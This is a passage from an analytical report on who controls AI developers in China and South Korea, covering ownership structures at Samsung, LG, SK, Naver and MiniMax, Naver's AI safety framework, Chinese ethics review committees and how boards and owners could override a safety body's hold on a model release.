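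The rules are stricter about deals between a company and its owner. MiniMax's prospectus says Yan will not vote at a shareholders' meeting on a transaction in which he has a material interest. Directors must also abstain when they or their associates have a conflict of interest in a deal with the company. Depending on the transaction, MiniMax may have to announce it, have the independent directors review it every year and ask the other shareholders to approve it.

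None of this would normally apply to an override of a safety hold, because releasing a model is not a deal between Yan and MiniMax, even if he expects the release to raise the value of his shares. He could take part in the board's decision like any other director, and the other shareholders would have no right to vote on it.

MiniMax will pay for independent professional advice when a director reasonably asks for it. The prospectus gives financial advisers as its example, but an independent director could try to use the provision to pay for an outside test of a model. Management might object that the provision is not meant for such tests, and the director would still need access to the model.

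Listing also forces companies to disclose more. A prospectus must describe the main risks to the business, and a listed company must publish annual reports and promptly announce information that is likely to move its share price significantly. An override might have to be announced if the model were important enough, but a quiet decision to release a model on schedule probably would not.

A resignation is more likely to make a dispute public. When a director of a Hong Kong-listed company resigns, the company has to announce the reasons the director gave, including any disagreement with the board. An independent director who lost a vote over a hold could therefore make the override public by resigning and citing it as the reason.

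Hong Kong's rules do not require an AI developer to have a safety body, let alone one that can delay a release. The measures that MiniMax's prospectus lists for keeping the company independent of Yan cover transactions, conflicts of interest and the make-up of the board, and none of them lets anyone delay a model's release.

### Who can elect and remove the directors

The table shows what power each controlling side has over the board and the articles of association. Moonshot's row uses the Beijing company's August register and may be out of date.

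| | Votes on ordinary matters | Most directors | Independent directors | Amending the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Yang: 51.8% | Yang alone | Yang alone | Yang needs support or a low turnout |
| MiniMax | Yan: about 69% | Yan alone | Yan has 22.7% and needs support or a low turnout | Yan has 22.7% and needs support |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders: 30.2% | The group, unless outsiders unite | The group, unless outsiders unite | The group needs support but can usually block |

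## How Korean business groups control their AI companies

A safety body at DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax would have to refuse a founder who also runs the company, but the person who controls a large South Korean company may be neither its chief executive nor a director. Many of South Korea's AI developers belong to a business group, a set of legally separate companies under common control. Family-run groups are called chaebols, and Samsung is the largest. Its main company, Samsung Electronics, makes chips and phones and develops the Gauss family of AI models. Chairman Lee Jae-yong has not been on the company's board since October 2019.

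### How a small stake controls a large company

Suppose a family owns 40 percent of a builder, the builder owns 40 percent of an insurer, and the insurer owns 40 percent of a phone maker. The family's economic interest in the phone maker is only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent. But if 40 percent is enough to win shareholder votes, the family can choose the builder's directors and, through them, the insurer's. It therefore controls the insurer's 40 percent of the votes at the phone maker.

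The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, measures this gap between ownership and control every year. In the 89 groups headed by a person, families held an average of 3.5 percent of the shares in group companies in 2026, while affiliates, the other companies in the same group, held 55.5 percent (서, 2026, *대기업 순환출자 고리·자기주식 비중 감소…소유-지배 괴리는 여전해*). All insiders together held 61.4 percent, one percentage point less than in 2025.

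Some groups also have circular shareholdings, in which the phone maker in this example would own part of the builder. This gives the family more votes without requiring it to invest more money. The law now prohibits such circles for the largest groups. The Commission's count of them fell from 1,435 to 233 in a year, with almost all of the drop coming from one group, Sajo.

The averages include unlisted subsidiaries that groups own outright, so insiders usually hold a much smaller share of a group's best-known company. At Samsung Electronics, the largest shareholder and related parties held 20 percent of the common shares at the end of March 2026, according to Samsung's *Shareholder Structure*. Foreign investors held 47 percent.

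### From Lee to Samsung Electronics

The 20 percent combines the shares of Lee, his relatives and several affiliates. In 2025 the main holdings were roughly as follows:

- Lee owned 20 percent of Samsung C&T, a construction and trading company.
- Samsung C&T owned 19 percent of Samsung Life Insurance, and Lee owned another 10 percent.
- Samsung Life owned 8.5 percent of Samsung Electronics, Samsung C&T owned 5 percent, and a second insurer, Samsung Fire & Marine, owned 1.5 percent.
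- Lee owned 1.6 percent of Samsung Electronics directly, and his mother and sisters owned about 3 percent.

Multiplying along each route gives Lee's economic interest in Samsung Electronics:

| Route | Calculation | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| His own shares | – | 1.6% |
| Through Samsung C&T | 20% × 5% | 1.0% |
| Through Samsung Life | 10% × 8.5% | 0.9% |
| Through Samsung C&T and then Samsung Life | 20% × 19% × 8.5% | 0.3% |
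| Total | | 3.8% |

Share gifts, sales and cancellations change these percentages a little every year. The exact figures are in the companies' latest reports on DART, Korea's public disclosure system.

Lee's side holds a fifth of the shares, while Liang Wenfeng directs 99.6 percent of the votes at DeepSeek. Electing a director in Korea requires a quarter of all shares and removing one requires a third, so Lee's side needs other shareholders' support to do either.

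Article 25 of the Fair Trade Act (translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute) also restricts how a group's financial and insurance companies, including the two insurers, can vote their shares. When a listed company elects directors, the insurers may vote, but generally only until the group's combined votes reach 15 percent of the company's shares. If three-quarters of the outside shares were voted, Lee's side would need about three in eight of those votes to fill a seat.

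It normally gets that support, because most investors vote for the candidates a board proposes. Shareholder votes explain only part of Lee's power, and much of the rest comes from his influence over who manages the company.

### The central office

Samsung's Future Strategy Office, a headquarters staff, long oversaw the whole group. Samsung dissolved it in 2017 after a corruption scandal and set up a smaller, temporary "business support task force" inside Samsung Electronics. In November 2025 the company turned the task force into a permanent business support office, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung chief's right-hand man steps back in early leadership reshuffle* (2025).

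The new office has three teams, for strategy, "management diagnosis" and personnel. Its head, Park Hark-kyu, had worked in the Future Strategy Office, and his predecessor became an adviser to Lee. Lee reportedly decided on the reshuffle himself. Samsung denied that it was reviving the old command centre and said the new office was much smaller. Outsiders cannot tell how much authority the office has over other Samsung companies, but an office that handles both strategy and personnel can have much influence without formal authority.

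Kim Yong-kwan's career shows how the central offices and the board connect. He worked on management diagnosis at the Future Strategy Office, then served in the task force before moving to the chip division in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Hold Annual General Meeting on March 18* reports that Samsung Electronics nominated him as a director in February 2026. He is now one of three executives on the board's Management Committee, of which Lee is not a member. The committee decides major business strategies, foreign partnerships and technology licences.

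### A chairman without a board seat

The agenda for that shareholders' meeting again did not include Lee's election to the board. Some in Korean business had expected him to return because the Supreme Court had confirmed his acquittal the previous July in a long-running case over a merger of Samsung companies. He was still not on the board in late October 2026 and was the only head of the four largest groups without a directorship, according to *범삼성가에 부는 ‘책임경영’…이재용 등기임원 복귀 ‘관심’* (배, 2026).

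In Korea, a "registered" executive is a director, and an "unregistered" executive is a manager without a board seat. At the end of April 2026, 24 of 89 group heads held no registered post at any company in their group (권, 2026, *대기업 89곳 중 85곳에 오너 일가 등기임원…407명 경영 참여*). Lee was one of them. Members of the controlling families worked as unregistered executives at 104 of 344 listed companies, according to the Commission's December figures (reported in 손, 2026, *대기업 상장사 30% 총수일가 미등기임원 재직…3년 연속 증가*).

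Registered directors and unregistered chairmen differ mostly in accountability. Shareholders elect a registered director and can remove him, the minutes record how he voted, and he may have to pay damages if his decisions harm the company. 김 (2026) explains in *김승연·이재현·정유경·이해욱…이사회엔 없고 보수는 최대* that none of this applies to an unregistered chairman. Under Korean company law, someone who gives instructions from outside the board can be held liable, but the claimant has to prove that the person gave them.

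Liang was also missing from DeepSeek's list of officers, but an analyst could find him by tracing the votes. At Samsung, the same method leads to a block of votes that cannot elect a director alone, so an analyst also has to find out who controls promotions, who attends the meetings where strategy is decided, and whom the division heads call before a launch.

### What this means for a safety body inside one company

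Lee has no vote on the board of Samsung Electronics and would have no formal power to override a safety committee there. If the committee put a hold on a model meant for the next phone, and Lee wanted the phone to launch on time, he could still tell the head of the phone division that the delay worried him. The division head could then ask the committee to recheck its tests.

Samsung's *Management Committee* lists the committee's decisions since 2012. They are mostly investments, property deals, loans, licences and changes to subsidiaries, and none is about releasing an AI model. Managers below the board probably make release decisions, so the independent directors, who make up most of the board, may never hear about or discuss them.

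If the safety body were a committee of the board, the directors would learn of its decisions, but those decisions would not be final. Samsung's *Board Committees* lists six committees, none for AI safety. The company notifies every director of what a committee approves, and any director can call a full board meeting within two days. The board can then vote again, unless the decision came from the audit committee. If the same rule covered a safety hold, executives could lift it only with the support of enough independent directors.

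The committee's staff would also worry about their careers. A researcher who upsets the phone division might hope to move to another Samsung company, but the people deciding on that move may belong to the same circle as the division's managers. Denying her a promotion would be enough to warn her colleagues, and the reason would be very hard to prove.

A hold also binds only the company that imposed it. The group could move the project to an affiliate whose safety body had not objected, or to one without a safety body. The OECD has noted that a group sometimes makes decisions that are bad for one of its companies, with unfair trading between affiliates as the standard example. Pressing one company to accept a risky model so that another can meet its launch date would be similar.

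If the committee gave way, its minutes might show only that it had received new information and changed its mind, and the company could truthfully report that nobody had overridden a hold. Samsung's written rules could also name the correct decision-maker without mentioning the person whose opinion mattered most. The fourth of the five questions, about who can override a hold and whether anyone records it, is therefore hard to answer at a business group.

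Board records across Korea give some reason to doubt that directors would intervene. 손 reported that the boards of listed group companies passed 10,500 of 10,549 items as proposed, and that independent directors opposed only 45. Directors may be less passive than these figures suggest, because managers may withdraw or change a proposal when they expect trouble. But boards with more family members and fewer independent directors passed more items unchanged, which suggests that a board's make-up affects its decisions.

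A board can restrain an unregistered chairman if it wants to. In late November 2026 Lee Hae-wook, the chairman of the DL group, caused a public row by summoning employees of the builder DL E&C on a Friday night. On 2 December the company's board barred him from giving staff direct orders, 김 reported. A similar rule could help a safety body by requiring anyone outside the normal chain of command to send instructions about a release to the board in writing. It is too early to know whether DL's rule will work.

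### Holding companies at LG and SK

LG and SK have a simpler structure than Samsung. In each group, the family owns a large part of a holding company, whose main business is owning shares in the group's other companies. The Asia Business Daily reported that by September 2025, 45 of 92 large groups had adopted this structure, and their controlling shareholders owned an average of 24.8 percent of the holding company.

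The table compares the two groups with Samsung and with Naver and Kakao, two internet companies that their founders built. The share figures are approximate and date from 2025, except for Samsung's.

| Company | Person in control | Shares held by that person's side | Seat on that company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | Lee Jae-yong | 20%, with family and affiliates | No |
| LG Corp. (holding company) | Koo Kwang-mo | 40%, with family | Yes |
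| SK Inc. (holding company) | Chey Tae-won | 25%, with family | Yes |
| Naver | Lee Hae-jin | 4% | Yes |
| Kakao | Kim Beom-su | 24%, with his investment company | No |

LG AI Research, which develops the Exaone models, is part of a management institute that LG Corp. owns outright. Koo's family can therefore control it through two companies, with no insurers or outside shareholders in between. Koo would have a clear line of authority to lift a hold there. He is a director of LG Corp., so if the decision went to its board, his vote would be recorded. But he would not need to involve the board if the institute's managers were willing to follow an informal request.

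An analyst should check for treasury shares, which a company holds in itself, because they carry no votes and so increase the other shareholders' voting power. They made up 24.6 percent of SK Inc.'s shares in the Commission's 2026 figures. If Chey's side still holds 25 percent of all shares, it has 33 percent of the votes (25 ÷ 75.4), almost enough to block a change to the articles. SK Inc. owns about 30 percent of SK Telecom, which develops the group's A.X models. As a director of SK Inc., Chey is accountable to its shareholders but not to SK Telecom's.

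Inherited control can also change hands through family disputes. Chey's wife asked for half of his SK Inc. shares in their divorce, but the first court refused. Koo's mother and sisters sued him over the inheritance that had brought him 8.76 percent of LG Corp. Both disputes appear in The Asia Business Daily's *Management by the Unregistered Chairman*. If the claimants had got the shares they wanted, the safety bodies in either group might have had to deal with a different owner.

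### Naver, Kakao and the "same person"

Lee Hae-jin founded Naver, which runs Korea's largest search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X models. In 2025 he owned about 3.7 percent of the company. The National Pension Service, which manages the state pension fund, owned about 9 percent, and the American fund manager BlackRock owned about 6 percent. Unlike Samsung's chairman, Lee cannot add the votes of a large block of shares held by affiliates to his own.

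The Fair Trade Commission still treats him as the person in control. Each year it designates the largest business groups and names a "same person" for each, the person or company that controls the group in practice. The choice helps determine which companies belong to the group and which relatives' dealings the group must disclose. The Commission designated 102 groups in 2026, up from 92, according to MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026).

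The designation can be controversial. For years, the Commission used a rare exception to name the online retailer Coupang's parent company as the group's controller. In April 2026 it named the founder, Bom Kim, instead, after looking into his brother's senior role in the business. Coupang said it would sue, according to Financial News' *KFTC says Coupang's controlling shareholder is Bom Kim* (2026).

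The designation is a good starting point for an analyst because it shows who the Commission considers to be in control of a group, even when that person isn't a director. But the Commission makes it for competition law purposes, so it doesn't show whether that person takes any part in decisions about AI models.

In 2024 Lee Hae-jin, like Samsung's Lee Jae-yong, held no registered post at his company. He returned to Naver's board in March 2025 after about eight years away and became its chairman. The Korea Times (2025) linked the move to growing competition from global AI companies. He now has a vote on the board that oversees Naver's safety framework, and his presence could make it harder for the other directors to refuse him. But the minutes record his vote, and he owns too few shares to keep his seat if the large investors voted against him.

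Kakao is closer to a traditional group. In 2025, its founder, Kim Beom-su, and related shareholders held 24 percent of the company. Kim owned about 13 percent directly, and his investment company, K Cube Holdings, owned most of the rest. He left Kakao's board in 2022. Kim didn't inherit his position, but a safety body at Kakao would still have to deal with an owner who controls a large block of votes without being a director.

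### The case for a strong chairman

Supporters of group control say that a family can plan for decades while a hired chief executive worries about the next quarter, that a chairman can act quickly, and that everyone knows who is responsible. Some people outside the families also support the business case. In October 2026, the head of the Fair Trade Commission acknowledged the groups' contribution to economic growth (The Korea Herald, *FTC chief acknowledges role of conglomerates in economic growth*, 2026). The chair of Samsung's own compliance committee has called a central "control tower" necessary for competitiveness, though he warned against one that served only top management.

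A chairman who plans for the long term could be more careful about AI. The Samsung family's shares were worth 101.6 trillion won in 2026, according to NewsTomato's *대기업 총수 일가 주식가치, 그룹 공정자산 10% 수준* (2026), and a disaster caused by a Samsung model could damage a brand used on products from phones to life insurance. But Lee has an economic interest of about 4 percent in Samsung Electronics, so he would bear only a small part of that company's losses. People outside the company could also suffer harm that its share price doesn't reflect.

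If Chairman Lee became worried about a model, he could probably have every Samsung company stop using it within a day, which no safety committee at a single affiliate could do. He could also overrule a committee that was delaying a model just as quickly.

The claim about responsibility is the hardest to reconcile with Lee's absence from the board. He has been held personally responsible for some of his actions, and went to prison twice over a bribery scandal. But criminal law would usually not hold him responsible for releasing a model against a committee's advice, because doing so is not usually a crime. Analysts quoted by The Asia Business Daily defended his absence by citing his work on global business and acquisitions, and an uncertain economy that made it hard to choose a time to return. Neither his workload nor the economy explains why shareholders should have no vote on him.

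Other chairmen have returned to company boards. Chung Yong-jin of the retail group Shinsegae became a director of one of its companies in June 2026, after 13 years without a board seat. If Lee did the same at Samsung Electronics, the minutes would record his vote on anything that reached the board, and shareholders could try to remove him as a director. But a safety committee would still depend on managers whose careers he can influence.

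## Reading a safety body's mandate: who appoints it, what it can stop and who decides last

A company's documents rarely show whether a chairman quietly pressed a safety body to give way, but they can show how much power the body had. Naver has published enough of its rules to answer most questions about who appoints its safety body, what the body can stop and who can overrule it. The main document is Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published in July 2026, and the company's board rules fill some of its gaps.

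### Naver's three layers

The framework divides responsibility among three layers. The teams that build and run Naver's services do the everyday safety work, following guidance from the AI Safety Center. The Center, which Naver set up in March 2026, belongs to the department of the chief responsibility officer, or CRO. The board of directors makes the final decision on AI safety matters. The framework lists the board's risk management committee in brackets after the board but doesn't explain how the two share the work.

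Naver writes that the Center "maintains its independence" while supporting the service teams, but doesn't explain how, or from whom. The CRO is Yoo Bong-seok, previously head of policy and risk management, according to Digital Today. The Center is outside the teams with launch deadlines, which should help it stay independent. But Yoo is an executive, and he and those teams presumably answer to the same chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon.

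Naver doesn't state who appoints the Center's head. Its board rules, *이사회 운영규정* (2026), list the appointments that directors vote on, which include the chief executive but not the CRO or the head of the Center. Management therefore probably chooses both and can probably replace them.

How closely Naver checks a service before launch depends on what people will use it for. Naver is strictest about uses that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats as high-impact, such as medical care and loan screening. If such a service could seriously affect people, Naver assesses its impact before launch and keeps evaluating it afterwards. Other services with a high expected impact need suitable safety measures before launch. For a narrow, low-impact service, Naver sets up basic measures and deals with problems after launch.

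Naver then determines whether a service meets its safety standards. It doesn't name the person who makes that judgement, and no clause requires Naver to hold back a service that fails. The review process, CHEC 2.0, is by name a "consultation". Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver says it used CHEC 2.0 on its AI Tab service at every stage from design to the launch in June. Naver hasn't disclosed whether the reviewers changed or delayed anything.

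### What changed after 2024

The earlier version, Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), required staff to withhold a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards until those were in place. It prohibited them from deploying any system that had a special purpose, such as work that could help make biochemical weapons, and also needed strong safeguards. The new version contains neither instruction.

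| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety unit | Future AI Center, under the chief executive | AI Safety Center, under the CRO |
| When Naver evaluates | Every three months for frontier models, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Before or after launch, depending on the service |
| Response to high risk | Withhold, or do not deploy | Assess before launch and keep evaluating |
| Who takes issues to the board | A risk management working group | Not stated |
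| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board or its risk management committee |

In January 2024 the Future AI Center reported directly to Choi. Its head, Ha Jung-woo, also ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver's cloud business, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. One person was responsible for advancing Naver's AI and judging its safety. Moving safety work to the CRO separates the two jobs, but it also puts another manager between the safety staff and the people who make the final decision.

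In 2024 Naver named two risks, people misusing AI and people losing control of it. The newer framework sorts risks by whom they affect and by whether they threaten life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment. Losing control of AI is no longer a category, so if the Center wanted to hold a model for that reason, it would have to argue that the model threatened lives.

Naver also releases some models for others to download. The framework covers model development, but its risk matrix sorts services by their use and reach, and a downloadable model can have thousands of uses outside Naver's own services, so it isn't clear which checks such a model would need.

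Naver's 90 percent score for board oversight in the 2025 comparison of safety policies applies to the older version of its policy, so an analyst should score the new version separately.

### A disagreement at Naver

Suppose the AI Safety Center finds that a new loan-screening agent unfairly rejects older applicants, but the service team wants to launch it on Monday. Under the framework, the team should follow the Center's guidance, but it doesn't have to delay the launch while the two disagree. Somebody would have to take the dispute to the board, which was the working group's job in 2024. The group now appears beside the CRO in the second layer, with no stated power to refer a matter upwards, so if Yoo sided with the service team, the directors might never hear about the dispute.

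The board rules don't list AI launches among the decisions directors must take. The closest item is an important new business. Matters below the board's thresholds go to the chief executive, Choi, who may refer them to the board if she considers them important. She could probably settle most disputes herself, even though the framework gives the board the final say on AI safety.

A director who did hear about the dispute could force a discussion. Any director can ask the chair to call a meeting, and can call it personally if the chair refuses without good reason. Meetings normally require three days' notice, but urgent ones don't. Independent directors can hire outside experts at Naver's expense, as long as they report the results to the board.

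If the launch came to a vote, the directors could send the proposal back for changes and vote again at the next meeting. This would work much like a hold, and regular meetings are normally two months apart. They could also reject the proposal, and nobody could then bring it back to the board in the same business year. The directors could do either only if someone had put the launch on the agenda.

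The full board has the final say over the risk management committee's decisions. As at Samsung, any director who objects to one can have the full board vote again. The chair can also take a minor or urgent matter to the board without the committee's usual prior review. The board can send the matter back to the committee if the reason for skipping review isn't good enough, but a competitor's launch might well persuade a majority that the matter was urgent.

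The chair is Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin. When a shareholder asked in March 2025 how he would lead the board, he said his role was "to support and cheer on the management team" in taking on bold challenges, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Return of CEO Lee Hae-jin*. He was talking about the business in general, and he might take a different view of a dangerous product.

The number of votes needed to lift a hold depends on who attends. In 2023, Naver had seven directors, five of them independent. On a board that size, at least five directors must attend, and a majority of those present decides. The two executives would need the votes of two independent directors if all seven attended, but only one if five did. The environmental and social committee was the only committee with an executive member that year. The board has changed since then, so an analyst should check the current members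 of both in Naver's latest annual report.

The board can also appoint and remove committee members by ordinary vote during their terms as directors. Shareholders would find it hard to remove an independent director from the board, but a simple majority of the other directors could remove her from the risk management committee.

Neither the framework nor the board rules require Naver to announce an override. The board's secretary records what directors said, and a shareholder can ask in writing to see the minutes, but the board decides whether to release them. Korean annual reports list the main board decisions and how independent directors voted, so an override by the full board might appear there as one line. If Choi settled the matter herself, it would probably not appear there.

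### The officer Naver protects better

Naver gives more protection to the manager who makes sure it obeys competition law. Under its fair-trade compliance rules, *공정거래 자율준수 규정* (2025), the chief executive nominates the manager and the risk management committee appoints them. The manager must work in a department that has no conflict of interest with the departments being reviewed. The manager can investigate staff, demand corrections and report directly to the committee on any matter. If the manager or the compliance staff face unfair treatment because of their work, or are at risk of it, Naver must correct the problem immediately.

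These rules also have weaknesses. The chief executive approves changes to them and can stand in for the manager. One clause gives her the highest authority over the compliance programme, but another names the committee as the highest decision-making body. Still, the rules specify several things that the AI framework does not.

Naver's general compliance policy, *규범준수 경영방침* (2026), also guarantees its compliance officer an independent position. Korea's Commercial Act adds a three-year term for that officer and requires a board vote for any appointment or dismissal. Naver could give the head of the AI Safety Center the same terms without a new law. It may already have done so in internal rules, because the Center was only four months old when the framework came out.

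### Ethics review committees in China

Chinese rules give some research committees a power that the written mandate of Naver's Center does not include. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which took effect in December 2023, require an organisation to set up an ethics review committee if it works in a field such as AI, medicine or the life sciences and its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The measures cover companies as well as universities and hospitals.

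A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant technology and in ethics or law. It must include both men and women and people from outside the organisation, but the measures set no minimum share of outsiders, so six of the seven members could be employees.

The committee can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it, and can later suspend or end a project it has approved. At least five members must attend, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present. If only five attend, approval takes four votes, so two members can block it. Work that needs a review may not start without approval, so a deadlock delays the project.

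The organisation must protect the committee's independence, but it also sets up the committee. The measures don't require independent directors or anyone else outside management to choose the members. At Kestrel, the founder could choose all seven herself, as long as they had the right mix of backgrounds. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed, so she could also appoint them for one year at a time.

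These committees were designed to review research, and their procedure is not well suited to the release of a finished model. A committee could refuse a risky experiment or suspend a development project, but it is less clear that it could stop a company from selling a model whose development it had already approved. For some sensitive projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, outside experts must normally check the committee's conclusion.

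In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate ethics rules for AI. The draft kept the system of company committees and also allowed companies to use outside ethics service centres. A company using a centre would no longer choose the individual reviewers, but it would still be their client.

### What Chinese developers have promised

An analyst can learn even less about who decides from voluntary commitments. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models, but a company can do both without letting those teams stop a release.

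Zhipu had signed a set of international commitments in Seoul that May, along with Samsung and Naver. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an agreed limit, and to assign roles and responsibilities for this. Each company could choose who would decide whether a model had crossed the limit, and could choose its chief executive.

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba do not appear to have published who makes the final decision when safety staff object to a release. Any of them may have a strict internal procedure, so an analyst should record the answers to questions two to four as unknown. Chinese organisations have to register their ethics committees on a national platform. An investor or large customer could ask for proof of registration, the committee's charter and an example of a project the committee refused.

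### Choosing a safety body's powers

An adviser can raise a vague worry early, because that won't stop anything, and the chief executive remains clearly responsible for the decision. But a chief executive who disagrees can proceed anyway, as Axon's did after its ethics board voted against armed drones. A body with a veto, or with written power to delay releases, as OpenAI's committee has, forces somebody to deal with its objection. Its mistakes can also do more harm, and management has a stronger reason to fill it with people who won't object. One compromise is to let the safety body impose a hold that the board can lift only by giving written reasons.

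A company must also decide whether a service can launch when no reviewer has acted. A company might launch 40 services a year but have reviewers who can examine only 10 of them properly. If launches go ahead unless someone stops them, 30 services reach the public without a proper check. If every launch needs approval, those 30 wait, or the reviewers start to approve them after a quick look. Naver's focus on high-impact services makes sense for this reason, but somebody has to sort the services first, and a team that can label its own product low-impact can avoid the strictest review. For the few models that could do great harm, requiring approval is safer, because a missed email or a reviewer's absence then delays the release instead of allowing it.

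A safety body that reports to the chief executive has practical advantages, because she knows the product and can assign engineers to a problem the same afternoon. She may also be the person who most wants the release. Independent directors have less at stake in a launch date, but they work part-time and depend on managers for information.

Independent directors may not see public safety as their job, either. In *사외이사에서 독립이사로*, the law professor 정준혁 (2026) writes that Korean independent directors at a company with a controlling shareholder should prevent conflicts between that shareholder and the others, and make sure that deals with related parties are fair. Where ownership is spread out, they should watch the managers on behalf of all shareholders. Neither role covers a model that endangers the public while making every shareholder richer, so a company that wants its independent directors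 to judge such a model should write that duty into the committee's charter. The safety body can report to both the directors and the chief executive, as Naver's fair-trade manager does, provided it can reach the directors without the chief executive's permission.

Removal at will lets a company replace a member who turns out to be incompetent or who blocks everything. A fixed term keeps such a member in place longer, but it also delays retaliation. If a company releases a major model every six months, a member with a three-year term will judge about six before her job is in question. Kestrel's professor, on a one-year contract, will judge two, and the second decision may come just as the founder is deciding whether to renew the contract. A single long term with no renewal would remove that pressure, though the company would regularly lose its most experienced reviewers.

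## What independent directors and committees have done when owners disagreed

Nobody has publicly documented an AI safety body in China or South Korea refusing a release that the company's owner wanted, though it may have happened in private. The closest evidence is how independent directors and oversight committees acted in other disputes at companies with a powerful owner, mostly over investments, deals and suspected lawbreaking.

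### Korean boards rarely vote no

In the Korea Fair Trade Commission's latest count, the boards of listed companies in large business groups passed 99.5 percent of items as proposed, and independent directors opposed 45 of 10,549. 손 reported that independent directors held 52.9 percent of the seats and attended 98.6 percent of the meetings, both five-year highs. Yet six years earlier, Moon (2020) reported the same pass rate in *Major Conglomerate Heads Do Not Register as Directors*.

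Having family members on the board makes a small difference to how often it approves proposals. In the Commission's 2024 figures, boards passed every item unchanged where the family held at least 30 percent of the seats, and 99.3 percent where it held less than 10 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *163 Companies with Unregistered Executives Who Do Not Take Responsibility*. Boards without a controlling family also agree with management most of the time. Directors at Korea's four largest financial holding companies passed 167 of 168 items unanimously in 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that an owner dominates a board.

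Critics call these boards rubber stamps, but directors and managers may instead be settling their disputes before the vote. The Asia Business Daily's *Survey of Board Agendas at 100 Listed Affiliates of Top Conglomerates* quotes an independent director who said that companies often don't submit items that the board is likely to reject. A company that drafts 100 proposals and passes them all would have the same voting record as one that drafts 110, drops ten because directors object, and passes the rest.

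The survey covered 2,929 items from 2025. Boards rejected or deferred eight after directors objected, and amended nine in response to independent directors' comments, so some directors have influence. But in most of the eight cases, the company's executives or controlling shareholder already agreed with the independent directors. When one independent director at LG Electronics opposed buying control of the robot maker Bear Robotics, the other six directors approved the purchase.

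Four of the nine amendments came from POSCO Holdings, a steel group with no controlling family. The board of Yuhan, a drug maker run by professional managers, has also delayed reorganisation and investment plans, NewsTomato reported in July 2026. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that directors find it easier to resist a hired manager than an owner.

Earlier drafts of proposals would show which explanation is right. A company would have to record each proposal when managers first showed it to a director, and whether they then changed it, withdrew it or sent it to a vote. If directors never resist, the final proposals should be nearly the same as the drafts. If they resist in private, the record should include withdrawn and rewritten drafts, probably more after a demanding director joins. The company would also have to record which proposals the owner wanted, because a board that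 stops a manager's favourite project may still give way to the owner.

An analyst can ask an AI company for the same kind of record. A safety committee that approved all 20 models it reviewed, but sent six back for repairs first, has shown more resistance than one that approved all 20 without sending any back. Minutes alone may not be reliable enough, because they are easier to rewrite afterwards than test reports and dated messages. In *회장 측근이 심사하고 의사록은 조작...금융지주 CEO 인선의 '불편한 민낯'* (November 2026), 김 reported that a special inspection of financial holding companies had found doctored minutes and independent directors who helped chairmen win another term.

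### The Samsung compliance committee

Samsung has an outside committee whose job includes monitoring its chairman. It dates from the retrial of Lee Jae-yong, who was charged with bribing South Korea's then president and her confidante. The appeal court told Samsung to set up a system to prevent further lawbreaking, and the committee began work in February 2020, as Park and Lee explain in *New Samsung Compliance Committee Chair Lee Chan-hee*. The judges had indicated that an effective system might count in Lee Jae-yong's favour at sentencing, so Samsung had a strong reason to make the committee credible.

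The first chair was Kim Ji-hyung, a former Supreme Court justice, and the other members included law and business professors and leaders of civic groups. The committee has six outside members and one from Samsung, according to Samsung's *Principles of Compliance and Ethics*. It covers eight companies, including Samsung Electronics. The current chair, Lee Chan-hee, used to head the Korean Bar Association.

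Ki-min Lee's *External Sponsorships, Internal Transactions Monitoring, and Merger Issues Must Also Be Reported* describes the committee's original powers. The companies must tell the committee about outside sponsorships, deals with one another and mergers. If top managers appear to have broken the rules, the committee can demand an investigation, and can take part in it if the company's investigation is inadequate.

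The committee has no veto, but a company that refuses a recommendation has to give the committee its reasons. If the committee finds them inadequate, it can repeat the recommendation. If the company refuses again, the committee can publish the dispute on its website.

The committee also depends on the companies it watches. Their boards approve its members, set its powers and budget, and could dissolve it. Its first secretariat included four people on loan from the companies' compliance departments and four outside recruits. The secretariat's head, however, came from outside Samsung and was a partner at the law firm led by Kim, the committee's chair.

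The committee's first recommendation led Lee Jae-yong to apologise publicly in May 2020. He promised not to pass control of Samsung to his children, and the group ended its long-standing no-union policy. The committee also gained the right to review board agendas in advance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-yong Holds Four Meetings with Compliance Committee, Emphasizes Transparent Management* (2025).

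Lee made these large concessions while awaiting his sentence, so it is hard to separate the committee's influence from the court's. The court judged that the committee did not meet its standard for effectiveness, as Jeong reported on the committee's first anniversary, and in January 2021 it sentenced Lee to two and a half years in prison.

The committee's more recent record is a better guide to what it can achieve without a judge behind it.

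In February 2025 the chair of Samsung's compliance committee said he had advised Lee Jae-yong to return to the Samsung Electronics board, and added that the company had "thought more deeply" about the matter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Compliance Committee on Lee Jae-yong's Failed Appointment as Registered Director*. He repeated the advice a year later, again without success.

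The committee's chair called this position on the Samsung chairman's accountability his personal view. Many members broadly agreed, but by February 2026 the committee had not voted to make it a formal recommendation, The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Compliance Chief Lee Chanhee* reported. Formal recommendations are the committee's main power. Without one, Samsung did not have to give reasons for refusing, and the committee could not start the process that ends in publication.

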